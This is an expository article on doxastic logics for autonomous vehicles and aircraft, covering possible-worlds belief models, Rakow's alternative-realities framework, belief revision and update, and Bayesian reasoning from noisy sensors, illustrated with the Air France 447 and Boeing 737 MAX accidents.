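# Doxastic Logics for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems: Modelling Belief, Projecting Futures and Choosing Actions

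## Why a machine's beliefs are modelled separately from the facts

A doxastic logic is a formal language for stating what an agent believes, including beliefs that are false. Philosophers developed such logics to study human belief. Computer scientists now also use them, along with the closely related logics of knowledge, to design and check cars, aircraft and robots that must act safely on imperfect information. A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic uses a program to build a picture of the road from camera images and radar returns, and it acts on that picture because it has no direct access to the traffic. In this literature, "belief" means little more than such a picture, so researchers can use the word without deciding whether a car has a mind.

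Beliefs can differ from the facts. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, motivate their logic with three air accidents in which this happened. The accidents killed 574 people in total.

### Three accidents

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. While it was cruising, ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French investigation authority, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 and the autopilot disconnected. The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 on the right. During that time the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed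 and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the thrust back to idle.

The aircraft's computers made matters worse because they were designed to discard the angle-of-attack reading (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the stall warning could not sound without it. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall, at an angle above 40 degrees, and resumed when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

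In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acted directly on false sensor readings. The MAX had a new function, MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. It took the angle from a single sensor. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, established in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, was wrong by about 21 degrees because it had been calibrated incorrectly during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered each push with nose-up trim, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter enough. All 189 people aboard died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the electric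 stabiliser trim. Neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopia's investigation bureau, EAIB, reports in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) that the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three quarters of a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. Four automatic nose-down commands followed, one of which did not move the stabiliser. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the bureau's finding that the probable cause was repeated and uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to the erroneous sensor input, and notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board contested the report.

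Martins and colleagues trace all three accidents to pilots' false beliefs. That explanation fits Air France 447 well but the two MAX crashes less well, though they were writing in 2019 and cited only preliminary reports for those two. KNKT lists pilot confusion among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air 610 crash, along with maintenance and the missing guidance on MCAS. But MCAS, the program that moved the stabiliser, also had a false belief, and that failure is more instructive for anyone designing an autonomous machine.

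An ordinary safety proof can also miss this failure. Martins and colleagues use the example of a toy aircraft that descends at 1,000 feet per second. It reconsiders at least once a second whether to descend, and does so only if it is above 1,000 feet. An engineer can prove that this aircraft never reaches the ground. But if the altimeter reads 100 feet too high, it shows 1,050 feet at a true altitude of 950, so the aircraft descends and a second later is 50 feet below ground level. The proof is correct for a machine whose rule tests the true altitude, but the real machine tests the altimeter reading. To state the rule the aircraft actually follows, a designer needs one symbol for the altitude and another for what the aircraft takes the altitude to be.

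### Possible worlds

The standard way of modelling belief goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In his analysis, a person believes something, such as that it is raining, exactly when it is true in every situation that their beliefs leave open.

Logicians call these situations possible worlds. A model has a set of worlds, a record of which basic statements are true in each, and an accessibility relation, which is easiest to picture as arrows. An arrow from world *w* to world *v* means that an agent in *w* considers *v* possible. Two operators follow:

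- B*p*, "the agent believes *p*", is true at *w* if *p* is true in every world that an arrow from *w* reaches.
- P*p*, "the agent considers *p* possible", is true at *w* if *p* is true in at least one of them.

Belief and possibility are duals, which means each can be defined from the other with two negations. A machine considers *p* possible exactly when it does not believe that *p* is false (P*p* = ¬B¬*p*), and it believes *p* exactly when it does not consider it possible that *p* is false (B*p* = ¬P¬*p*).

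An agent that does not believe the lane is clear may believe it is occupied or have no view either way, and the difference matters for safety. A car programmed to turn unless it believes the lane is occupied will turn when it has no view. It acts on P(clear), meaning that it considers a clear lane possible, when a careful designer would want it to act only on B(clear), meaning that it believes the lane is clear. The weaker test can still be useful. Martins and colleagues sketch a controller that descends at full rate only if the pilot believes the aircraft is safely above its cruising height, and at half that rate if the pilot merely considers it possible.

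One can describe Boeing's repair of MCAS in the same terms. The revised software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. When the readings conflict, two worlds remain possible, one in which the nose is too high and one in which it is not. The software no longer acts on the belief that the nose is too high when that is true in only one of them.

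### From knowledge to belief

Which principles should belief obey? Each of the usual candidates corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(*p* → *q*) → (B*p* → B*q*) | If the agent believes that *p* implies *q*, and believes *p*, it believes *q* | None |
| D | B*p* → ¬B¬*p* | The agent never believes both a statement and its negation | At least one arrow leaves every world |
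| 4 | B*p* → BB*p* | If the agent believes something, it believes that it does | If *w* reaches *v* and *v* reaches *u*, then *w* reaches *u* |
| 5 | ¬B*p* → B¬B*p* | If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | If *w* reaches both *v* and *u*, then *v* reaches *u* |
| T | B*p* → *p* | Whatever the agent believes is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |

The axioms K, T, 4 and 5 together give S5, the usual logic of knowledge. D follows from T, because beliefs that are all true cannot contradict each other. The arrows in S5 sort the worlds into groups in which every world reaches every other, and the actual world always belongs to the group that the agent considers possible. Replacing T with D gives KD45, the usual logic of belief. An agent in KD45 is still consistent and aware of its own beliefs, but the actual world may not be among the worlds it considers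 possible.

An example with three possible worlds is enough to show why a machine's beliefs are modelled separately from the facts. A car is about to turn across the oncoming lane into a side street, and a van hides an approaching motorcycle from the car's sensors.

| World | Oncoming lane clear? | Side street free? | Worlds the car considers possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (the facts) | No | Yes | *w*₂, *w*₃ |
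| *w*₂ | Yes | Yes | *w*₂, *w*₃ |
| *w*₃ | Yes | No | *w*₂, *w*₃ |

In *w*₁ the car believes that the lane is clear, because the lane is clear in both *w*₂ and *w*₃. The belief is false, so T fails. D still holds, because the car does not also believe that the lane is occupied. The arrows from *w*₂ and *w*₃ lead to the same two worlds, so the car believes that it believes the lane is clear, as 4 requires. It has no belief about the side street and believes that it has none, as 5 requires. The car also believes that its belief about the lane is correct, because that belief is true in *w*₂ and *w*₃. In every KD45 model, an agent believes that its beliefs are true, so it cannot find a mistake by examining them and needs a new observation or an outside check.

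Giving *w*₁ an arrow to itself restores T. The condition for axiom 5 then forces arrows from *w*₂ and *w*₃ back to *w*₁, so every world reaches all three. The car no longer believes that the lane is clear. It considers an occupied lane possible, and a cautious controller waits. The motorcycle is still hidden, and T guarantees only that the actual world is among those the car considers possible.

In engineering terms, that guarantee is an assumption about sensors. If an altimeter is never wrong by more than 100 feet, and the aircraft considers every altitude within 100 feet of the reading possible, then the true altitude is always among them and the aircraft's belief about its altitude amounts to knowledge. An error larger than the designer allowed for, like the 21 degrees on Lion Air 610, breaks the guarantee. A designer who works in S5 throughout assumes such errors never happen. d4L, the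 logic that Martins and colleagues propose, avoids this assumption by using no arrows and keeping the facts in a record separate from the agent's possible worlds.

### Beliefs that the designer ascribes

A well-known objection to this approach is what philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. Axiom K, together with the rule that an agent believes every logical truth, implies that the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has yet proved. People plainly don't reason this way. The Air France pilots had a stall warning, heavy buffeting and, after about a minute, valid speeds, but they never concluded that they were stalling. BEA describes the pilot flying as combining actions against overspeed with actions against a stall, which is hard to reconcile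 with an agent that draws every conclusion from one consistent set of beliefs.

Designers ascribe beliefs to a machine in order to analyse it, without claiming that it has a mind. "The car believes the lane is clear" means that the lane is clear in every situation compatible with the information on which the car acts. By this definition, the car believes anything that is true in all those situations, whether or not its processor has computed it.

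One way to view the engineer is as a second agent, whom the same family of logics also covers.

 

*A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) uses a dynamic epistemic logic, in which events change what an agent knows, to define how engineers build knowledge about a system by testing and analysing it. The machine's beliefs need a separate account from the engineer's. An engineer may know that an altimeter can err by 100 feet while the aircraft's program makes no allowance for the error. Both sensor readings were present aboard Lion Air 610, but MCAS used only one. An analyst who modelled MCAS as having both would have attributed to it a doubt that did not affect its actions.

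The reply works for analysis on paper, but less well for a machine that must evaluate its own beliefs while driving. If the rule is "turn only if you believe the gap is long enough", a program must check whether the gap is long enough in every situation the machine has not ruled out, and finish before the gap closes.

### Time and an opponent

Belief as described so far concerns a single moment, while the goals of a car concern whole journeys. Engineers usually state such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of infinite sequences of states. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

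- X*p*, "next *p*": *p* is true in the next state.
- F*p*, "eventually *p*": *p* is true now or in some later state.
- G*p*, "always *p*": *p* is true now and in every later state.
- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true in every state before that.

"Always" (G) and "eventually" (F) are duals, just as belief and possibility are, since G*p* = ¬F¬*p*. The turning car's task is G(no collision) ∧ F(turned). G(no collision) is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. F(turned) is a liveness property, which no finite wait can violate because the car might still turn later. "Until" (U) requires its second condition to come true eventually, so "wait U clear" is false if the lane never clears, even if the car waits forever.

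Temporal and doxastic operators also combine, and their order matters. BF(turned) means the car now believes it will turn at some point. FB(turned) means that at some point it will believe it has turned. A faulty position sensor could cause that belief while the car is still standing at the junction. In computer scientist Astrid Rakow's framework, each possibility is therefore a whole history with its possible futures.

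The car controls only part of what happens. Other drivers choose their speeds, vans block the view and sensors fail. Engineers therefore plan for the worst case by treating the environment as the opponent in a game. At each step the environment makes a move and the system responds with an action. The system's strategy is the rule that picks each action based on the history so far. A strategy wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the LTL formula whatever the environment does. The car cannot safely guarantee F(turned) against an unrestricted opponent, because the game allows an endless stream of traffic, so the designer has to add an assumption, such as that a sufficient gap always eventually appears.

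False and incomplete beliefs make the game harder because a strategy can respond only to differences that the system can detect. The car has the same information and the same belief in *w*₁ and *w*₂, so it must take the same action in both. If it turns, it completes the turn in *w*₂ but turns into the motorcycle's path in *w*₁.

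## Writing down the world, the goals and the possible beliefs

To check whether a car might turn into the path of something it has not noticed, an engineer needs a model of the junction and a separate model of what the car may believe about it. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) provides both and explains them using two cars on a small grid. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) adds detail and revises some definitions. The framework is for early design, when the models are still simple and engineers are choosing what the system will sense and be able to represent.

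### Two cars on a grid

Rakow calls the autonomous car "ego". It drives along row 1 of the grid, and its goal is to turn left across row 2, the oncoming lane, into a side street that begins at row 3. The side street is at tile 2. Ego starts at tile 1, and another car comes towards it along row 2, starting at tile 4. In each step ego can either move one tile forward or turn and move one tile. It cannot wait, so if it does not turn at tile 2, it drives past the side street.

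The other car is either slow or fast. A slow car moves one tile in every step. A fast car moves two tiles in its first step and one in each step after that.

| Time | Ego, if it turns | Slow car (row 2) | Fast car (row 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Row 1, tile 1 | Tile 4 | Tile 4 |
| After one step | Row 1, tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 2 |
| After two steps | Row 2, tile 2 | Tile 2: collision | Tile 1: clear |

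Ego should turn only if the other car is fast, because a fast car will have passed the side street by the time ego crosses the lane.

Ego cannot directly observe which type of car it faces, and because its distance sensor is broken, it cannot observe where the other car is either. It can observe its own position and the other car's colour, which indicates the type because slow cars in this example are blue and fast cars are red. But the colour sensor works only when the cars are less than two tiles apart. At two tiles or more, as at the start, it shows blue cars as red and red cars as blue.

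### The design-time world

Rakow writes all this down as a labelled Kripke structure, *W* = (*S*, *Ed*, *L*, *I*). The arrows in this structure stand for the passage of time, whereas those in the previous section led from a world to the worlds an agent considered possible there.

- *S* is the set of states, each a snapshot of the junction.
- *Ed* is the set of edges, the arrows from each state to the states that can come next.
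- *L* labels each state with the statements that are true in it, and each edge with the actions that bring about that step.
- *I* is the set of initial states. Here there are two, one with a slow blue car and one with a fast red car.

The actions on the edges are joint actions. Each pairs a move by ego with a simultaneous move by the environment, such as "ego turns, the other car moves one tile". Ego controls only its own move. Every joint action must lead to some state from every state, even when the action is impossible, such as turning where there is no side street. Rakow sends impossible actions to a special state labelled *undef*, for "undefined".

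The state labels include the other car's true colour and, as a separate statement, the colour that ego perceives. This is how a sensor error gets into the model. It is the same precaution as using one symbol for an aircraft's altitude and another for the altimeter reading. The observations are the statements whose values ego can read, whether or not the readings are accurate. If a slow car approaches and ego drives straight on, ego's observed history in Rakow's example is red at tile 1, then blue at tiles 2, 3 and 4. (By the stated sensor rule the last reading should be red again, since the cars are then three tiles apart, but ego has already passed the side street.)

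This structure is the design-time world. It is the ground truth during design, so a belief counts as false if it is false there. Engineers build it from an analysis of where the system will operate, including the tests the system must pass, and may draw on databases of traffic scenarios. The model still differs from the real road, and Rakow leaves that gap to later design steps. The example has such a gap because its model compares positions only at the end of each step. When ego turns behind a fast car, it enters a tile in the same step as the other car leaves it, and the model treats this as safe. A real design would need a finer grid or a model with continuous time.

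### Ranked goals

Ego's goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, ranked by priority. The variables *x*ₑ and *y*ₑ are Ego's tile and row, and *x*ₒ is the other car's tile.

1. G¬*undef*: ego never makes an impossible move.
2. G((*x*ₑ = 2 ∧ *y*ₑ = 2) → *x*ₒ ≠ 2): whenever ego is on the crossing tile, the other car is not.
3. F(*y*ₑ = 3): ego eventually reaches the side street.

A run of the system satisfies the list up to priority *n* if it meets every goal from 1 to *n*. If ego hits a slow car while turning, the run satisfies the list only up to priority 1. Reaching the side street afterwards does not raise that level, because a more important goal has already failed. Driving straight on satisfies the list up to priority 2, which is the best ego can do against a slow car. Against a fast car, it can achieve all three goals.

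An earlier version of the approach, in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), gave each combination of goals a numerical weight. Weights can express finer trade-offs than a strict ranking, but the designer has to choose numbers under which no gain in speed ever outweighs a collision. Ranking collision avoidance strictly above speed guarantees this.

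### Alternative realities

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, start from the ordinary kind of possible world. Such a world can record that the other car is fast, but not what "fast" means, which is that the car will move two tiles in its first step and be clear of the junction after two steps. An agent needs that information to predict the results of its actions.

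Rakow therefore represents each possibility as an alternative reality, a pair *r* = (*W*, *S*c). *W* is a Kripke structure with states, actions and edges like those of the design-time world, and *S*c is the set of states in *W* that ego thinks it may be in now. In the 2023 definition, every current state must be reachable from an initial state, and no path may contain more than one current state. The current state thus divides a path into a believed past and a possible future. A belief is a set of such realities, *B* = {*r*₀, …, *r*ₙ}.

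Suppose ego has moved one step and believes that the other car is fast. Its belief may then consist of a single reality. In the past of this reality, the other car started at tile 4 and moved to tile 2. Ego turns behind the other car in one future of this reality and drives straight on in another. Ego can simulate its options inside this reality before it acts.

Many logics combine time with knowledge, and Friedman and Halpern add time to their own models, so time alone does not set Rakow's framework apart. In the temporal logics of knowledge that Rakow compares with the framework, an agent knows whatever is true in every history of the system that looks the same to it as the actual one, and the actual history is always among these. In Rakow's framework, an alternative reality is a separate structure, and none of the realities in a belief has to match the design-time world. In the previous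 section's motorcycle example, the car's belief also left out the truth, but the car was wrong only about which facts held. In Rakow's framework, a car can also be wrong about how the world works. It may believe that its brakes have an effect they do not have, or that it is in a situation that could never arise in the design-time world.

Rakow permits such beliefs because a car's memory and processor are limited, and a crude picture of the road is good enough if it leads to the right action. In one example, the colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue, so ego is always wrong about the other car's colour. But the worlds ego considers possible are also wrong about which cars are dangerous, so the errors offset each other and ego does as well as if it knew the facts. This design would be risky to maintain, because if a mechanic repaired the sensor without changing the software, ego would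 start turning in front of slow cars.

The framework leaves out beliefs about beliefs. Ego can believe that the other car will slow down, but not that the other driver thinks ego will wait. Rakow considers this acceptable for safety-critical decisions, which usually rest on cautious assumptions about what others might do.

### Hard beliefs

An engineer rarely wants a car to work out everything from its sensors. Some statements can be built in, such as that cars drive on the road and not under it. Others can come from a trusted source during a journey, such as a traffic control system. Rakow collects them in a knowledge base and writes them in Belief-LTL, which puts an operator in front of an ordinary temporal formula *φ*:

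- K*φ* is true if *φ* holds on every path from an initial state in every reality of the belief.
- K*ᶜφ* is true if *φ* holds on every path from a current state in every reality.
- B*φ*, short for ¬K¬*φ*, means that ego considers *φ* possible.

Rakow writes K where the previous section used B, and B where it used P. K does not stand for knowledge in the strict sense, because K*φ* can be true of ego's belief when *φ* is false in the design-time world.

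K(*x*ₑ = 1) means ego believes it started at tile 1, while K*ᶜ*(*x*ₑ = 3) means it believes it is at tile 3 now. Both operators cover every path, including those on which ego acts foolishly. Even when ego is sure the other car is fast, KF(*y*ₑ = 3) is false, because ego could still drive past the side street. K is therefore better suited to stating rules about the world than to predicting success, which depends on the strategy ego follows.

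Belief-LTL can express what ego now believes about the future, as in BF(turned), but not what ego will come to believe, as in FB(turned). Rakow sketches an extension that could express the latter by applying temporal operators to sequences of beliefs.

In the example ego has five hard beliefs. The symbol ↔ means "exactly when".

| Hard belief | Formula |
|---|---|
| The other car is never beyond tile 4 | KG((*x*ₒ ≠ 5 ∧ *x*ₒ ≠ 6) ∨ *undef*) |
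| Ego can turn only at tile 2 | KG(*x*ₑ ≠ 2 → (*y*ₑ = 1 ∨ *undef*)) |
| Ego starts at tile 1 | K(*x*ₑ = 1) |
| The other car's type never changes | KG((slow → X(slow ∨ *undef*)) ∧ (fast → X(fast ∨ *undef*))) |
| A car that looks red is fast, and one that looks blue is slow | KG((fast ↔ looks red) ∧ (slow ↔ looks blue)) |

The belief about colours is false in the design-time world. At the start, a slow car looks red.

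### A false belief and its correction

The belief formation function takes the whole history of observations and the current knowledge base, and returns one of the beliefs that ego can represent. Rakow calls the function knowledge-consistent if every belief it returns satisfies the knowledge base at that moment.

Suppose the other car is blue and slow. At tile 1 the sensor swaps the colours, so ego sees red. Its hard beliefs leave only one reality, in which a fast red car has just set off from tile 4. Ego is certain of something false and expects to be able to turn safely.

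Both cars then move one tile. They are now close enough for the sensor to work, and ego sees blue. The function in Rakow's example gives more weight to the recent observation and returns a new belief, again with a single reality, in which the other car is blue and slow, started at tile 4 and is now at tile 3. Ego therefore expects a collision if it turns. It has only just reached the junction, so the correction comes in time. If the other car is red and fast, ego first believes that the other car is slow, and learns one step later that turning is safe.

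Ego has changed its mind about the car's type while holding the hard belief that the type never changes. This is consistent because the hard belief applies within each reality. The car was fast throughout the old reality and has been slow throughout the new one. The hard belief about colours must also hold at every moment of the new reality, including the start, so ego now believes that the car looked blue from the beginning, even though its sensor had reported red.

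Rakow's definition allows this, along with much odder behaviour. A function may return the belief that an object is red when every observation was blue, or that it is a house at one moment and a tree at the next. Theories of belief change usually forbid such jumps. Friedman and Halpern, for example, want an agent to take in new information while changing its other assessments as little as possible. Rakow leaves the function unconstrained because several components may produce a car's beliefs, and nothing ensures that the result is rational. An engineer who wants steadier beliefs has to add that as a requirement.

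### What the engineer has to choose

The set of possible beliefs must be finite, and the engineer chooses which beliefs to include. Rakow's ego can represent four road layouts, which differ in the length of the road, the position of the junction and the places where the cars start. With two types of car, that makes eight starting situations. A belief is a non-empty set of these situations, so there are 255 possible beliefs before either car has moved. A larger set of beliefs takes more memory and computing time, but if the set is too small, ego may be unable to represent a danger it meets.

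When evidence conflicts, a system should often keep several realities open. In an example from Damm and colleagues, a car approaches an obstacle in its lane while another comes up from behind in the next lane. Radar indicates that the second car is fast, but lidar, which measures with laser light, indicates that it is slow. The first car considers both possible, and in either case it can safely stay in its lane until the other has passed. But it would prefer to change lanes behind a fast car and in front of a slow one, so no single plan for changing lanes suits both possibilities. If the other car reports that it is fast, and the first car trusts the report more than its own sensors, it can discard the slow possibility. Damm and colleagues also label each possible world with the evidence for it, which helps a designer trace a bad decision to the sensor that caused it. Rakow's realities have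 neither these labels nor probabilities.

Ego's doubt about its own position can be just as awkward. If ego thinks it may have started at tile 1 or tile 2, it must consider one reality in which it should turn at once and another in which it should first drive on.

Hard beliefs reduce this kind of doubt. Three of ego's five hard beliefs are enough to rule out all but one of the four road layouts. Hard beliefs can also replace sensors, since a car that is certain where the junction is doesn't have to detect it. Rakow gives the example of a road that is slippery on a cold, wet January morning. An engineer can add a rule that it will still be slippery a millisecond later, so the car doesn't have to keep checking. The knowledge base can also vary from one state of the design-time world to another. If an engineer adds a statement only at states where it is true, a knowledge-consistent system will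 always be right about it at those states.

Ego's false hard belief about colours was harmless in the example because the sensor recovered before ego had to decide. Rakow also considers a sensor that never recovers. A slow blue car then looks red all the way to the junction, so ego believes the car is fast and turns into it. A fast red car looks blue, so ego drives on and misses a turn it could have made safely. These are the worst possible decisions, yet ego reasons correctly from what it believes. Each of its beliefs satisfies the knowledge base, so a test for knowledge-consistency would not detect the error. An engineer can still find it by running ego's decisions against the design-time world, where the collision shows up. Rakow lets the knowledge base contain false statements partly so that engineers can find rules that are too crude.

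Other false hard beliefs would pass that test. Suppose that on a real road a fast car starts from tile 5. After one step it is at tile 3, and after two it is at tile 2, where a slow car from tile 4 would be. Ego correctly sees that the car is red and infers that it is fast. But Ego is certain that no car starts beyond tile 4, so it believes that this one is already at tile 2 and about to clear the junction. Ego turns, and the cars collide. Ego can represent a car that starts further back, but the hard belief rules out that possibility, and with a broken distance sensor no observation can restore it. Testing against the design-time world would not reveal the mistake, because no car in that world starts beyond tile 4.

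## Updating beliefs from noisy sensors

Rakow's belief formation function can return any belief after any observation, so engineers still have to decide how a car should change its beliefs when a sensor reading arrives. They must decide whether the reading concerns an unchanged world or one that has changed, and whether to represent yes-or-no beliefs as sets of possibilities or degrees of belief as probabilities.

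### Revision and update

A car on a two-lane road believes that exactly one lane is blocked ahead, but does not know which. It then learns that the left lane is blocked. What should it believe about the right lane?

Suppose a car knows that exactly one of two lanes is blocked, but not which, and then receives news that the left lane is blocked. If the news comes from a traffic service that has located the original blockage, the road has not changed, and the car can conclude that the right lane is free. Logicians call this revision. If the news is that a lorry has just broken down in the left lane, the road has changed, and the car needs to update its beliefs instead. The original blockage could still be in either lane, so the right lane may be blocked as well. A car that used revision in this second case would move into the right lane, certain that it was free.

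The standard theory of revision, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It has six basic postulates about what an agent should believe after learning a statement *p*:

- Closure: the new beliefs include all their own logical consequences.
- Success: they include *p*.
- Inclusion: they include nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs together with *p*.
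- Vacuity: if *p* does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds *p*.
- Consistency: the new beliefs do not contradict each other, unless *p* contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent statements lead to the same new beliefs.

Two more postulates together imply that learning "*p* and *q*" has the same effect as learning *p* and then adding *q*, provided *q* is consistent with what the agent believes after learning *p*.

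Vacuity works for the traffic report but not for the lorry. "The left lane is blocked" does not contradict anything the car believed, so under vacuity the car still believes that only one lane is blocked, even though the lorry may have blocked a second. In the early 1990s Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon therefore gave update its own postulates. Their method works out how the change would alter each possible world separately, then collects the results. A world where the right lane was blocked becomes one where both are, and a world where the left lane was blocked stays the same.

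The Success postulate requires a program to believe every new statement it accepts as input, which is a problem when a sensor is wrong. The left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 wrongly read 74.5 degrees, and a program given the statement "the angle is 74.5 degrees" would have to believe it. A designer can avoid this by using the true statement "the sensor reads 74.5 degrees" instead, but then the program needs another rule for how much to infer about the angle from a reading.

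### What yes-or-no beliefs leave out

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018; first published in 1999) supplies such a rule. Its motivating example is a position sensor that is never wrong by more than 2 units. A robot takes many readings, all between 2.8 and 3.1. With yes-or-no beliefs, it can rule out only positions below 1.1 and above 4.8, and a hundred more readings of 3 would not narrow that range. Logics of yes-or-no belief can take in observations, for example through d4L's learning operator or the event models of dynamic epistemic logic, but in their basic form these methods add or remove possibilities without weighing them.

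Belle (2020) argues in *Logic, Probability and Action* that when a statement is uncertain, an agent also needs to know whether it is more likely true or false, and by how much. Such degrees of belief require an estimate of how often each sensor error occurs, whereas yes-or-no beliefs require only a limit on the error, which a manufacturer may be able to guarantee.

### Weights on situations

Bacchus and colleagues start from the situation calculus, a logic of action in which a situation consists of a starting point and every action taken since. The expression do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from action *a* in situation *s*. A robot considers many situations possible and gives each a weight. Its degree of belief in a statement, written Bel, is the total weight of the possible situations where the statement is true, divided by the total weight of all possible situations.

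Noisy actions have two values. In advance(*x*, *y*), the robot tries to move a distance *x* and actually moves *y*. In sense(*x*, *y*), the sensor shows *x* when the true value is *y*. The robot observes only *x*, so it cannot tell apart two actions that differ only in *y*. The designer provides a likelihood function ℓ, which gives the probability of each such action in each situation. After the robot acts, it considers every action that fits what it observed, and weighs the results by one rule:

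weight of do(*a*, *s*) = weight of *s* × ℓ(*a*, *s*)

Suppose a sensor changes nothing in the world and its readings depend only on the true value. Bacchus and colleagues then derive Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, as a consequence of their axioms:

Bel(*t* after reading *x*) = Bel(*t*) × ℓ(*x*, *t*) ÷ Σ [Bel(*t*′) × ℓ(*x*, *t*′)]

Here *t* is a possible true value, ℓ(*x*, *t*) is the probability of reading *x* when the true value is *t*, and the sum covers every possible true value *t*′. Statisticians call this step conditioning.

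For example, an autonomous car might need to tell whether an oncoming car is red or blue. Its sensor reports the right colour 90% of the time for either colour, and the autonomous car starts by assigning each colour a probability of 50%.

| | Weight of "red" | Weight of "blue" | Degree of belief in "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After one red reading | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90 |
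| After a second red reading | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.405 ÷ 0.410 ≈ 0.988 |

If the second reading were blue, the degree of belief that the car is red would return to 0.50. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one car in twenty is red, a single red reading raises the degree of belief from 0.05 to just 0.32.

The figure of 0.988 also assumes that the two readings err independently. If low sun caused one false reading, it will probably cause another a moment later. If both readings always share the same error, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 0.90. The faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 had a constant error, so a program that treated its readings as independent would have assigned a higher probability to a false angle with each one.

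A designer who foresees such a fault can include it in the model, because the likelihood may depend on anything in the situation, including earlier readings. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves much less accurately on a slippery surface. Similarly, if the likelihood for Rakow's colour-swapping sensor depended on distance, a red reading from far away would count as evidence that the car is blue.

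The framework also guards against a common misuse of Bayes' rule. For example, a robot assigns a probability of one half to a room containing a book and one half to the light being on. It can detect the book only if the light is on, so when it detects the book, it should be certain that the light is on. Conditioning on "there is a book in the room" instead gives a probability of one half, because the book's presence is independent of the light. The correct evidence is that the robot detected the book, which the likelihood function allows only when the light is on.

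### Moving makes beliefs less certain

Movement changes the world, so it calls for update. When a robot makes an exact move, all of each situation's weight moves to a successor situation in which the robot has a new position. Bacchus and colleagues relate this to imaging, the philosopher David Lewis's method of transferring probability from one world to another. A noisy move splits each situation's weight among several successors, which leaves the robot less sure of its position.

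In their example, a robot on a line gives position 10 a probability of 0.5 and positions 8, 9, 11 and 12 a probability of 0.125 each. Its sensor is right half the time and otherwise reads one unit too high or too low, with equal probability. Its moves have the same pattern of errors.

| Event | Most likely position | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.50 |
| Reads 11 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Reads 11 again | 10 and 11 | 0.44 each |
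| Moves back exactly 2, reads 9, moves forward exactly 2 | 11 | 0.62 |
| Tries to move forward 1 (noisy) | 12 | 0.40 |
| Tries to move back 1 (noisy) | 11 | 0.33 |
| Reads 11 | 11 | 0.58 |

After the first reading of 11, the robot's best guess is still 10 because it favoured 10 so strongly at the start. After the two noisy moves, it returns to the same best guess as before, but it is only about half as confident and needs another reading to regain that confidence.

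If all beliefs and errors follow normal distributions, the same rule gives the Kalman filter, a standard method in robotics that stores only a mean and a variance for each quantity. Suppose an aircraft believes it is at 2,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 100 feet, and an altimeter with the same standard deviation reads 2,100. The two sources are equally reliable, so the new mean is halfway, at 2,050, and the standard deviation falls to 71. The aircraft then descends 1,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 50. Its mean becomes 1,050, and because the variances add up, its standard deviation rises to 87.

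The original framework could only approximate a normal distribution with a discrete one, but Belle reports that later work removed this limit. A Kalman filter needs a complete starting distribution, whereas the logic lets a designer state just the constraints they are sure of, even if many distributions satisfy them, and derive what follows.

### Why "believed" cannot mean "above a threshold"

A controller that has to act can count a statement as believed once its probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, but such beliefs do not obey KD45, the usual logic of belief. In KD45, an agent that believes two statements always believes their conjunction. Suppose the turning car gives a probability of 0.95 to "the oncoming lane is clear" and 0.95 to "the side street is free". If the statements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The car then believes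 each statement but not their conjunction, and it needs both to be true to turn safely.

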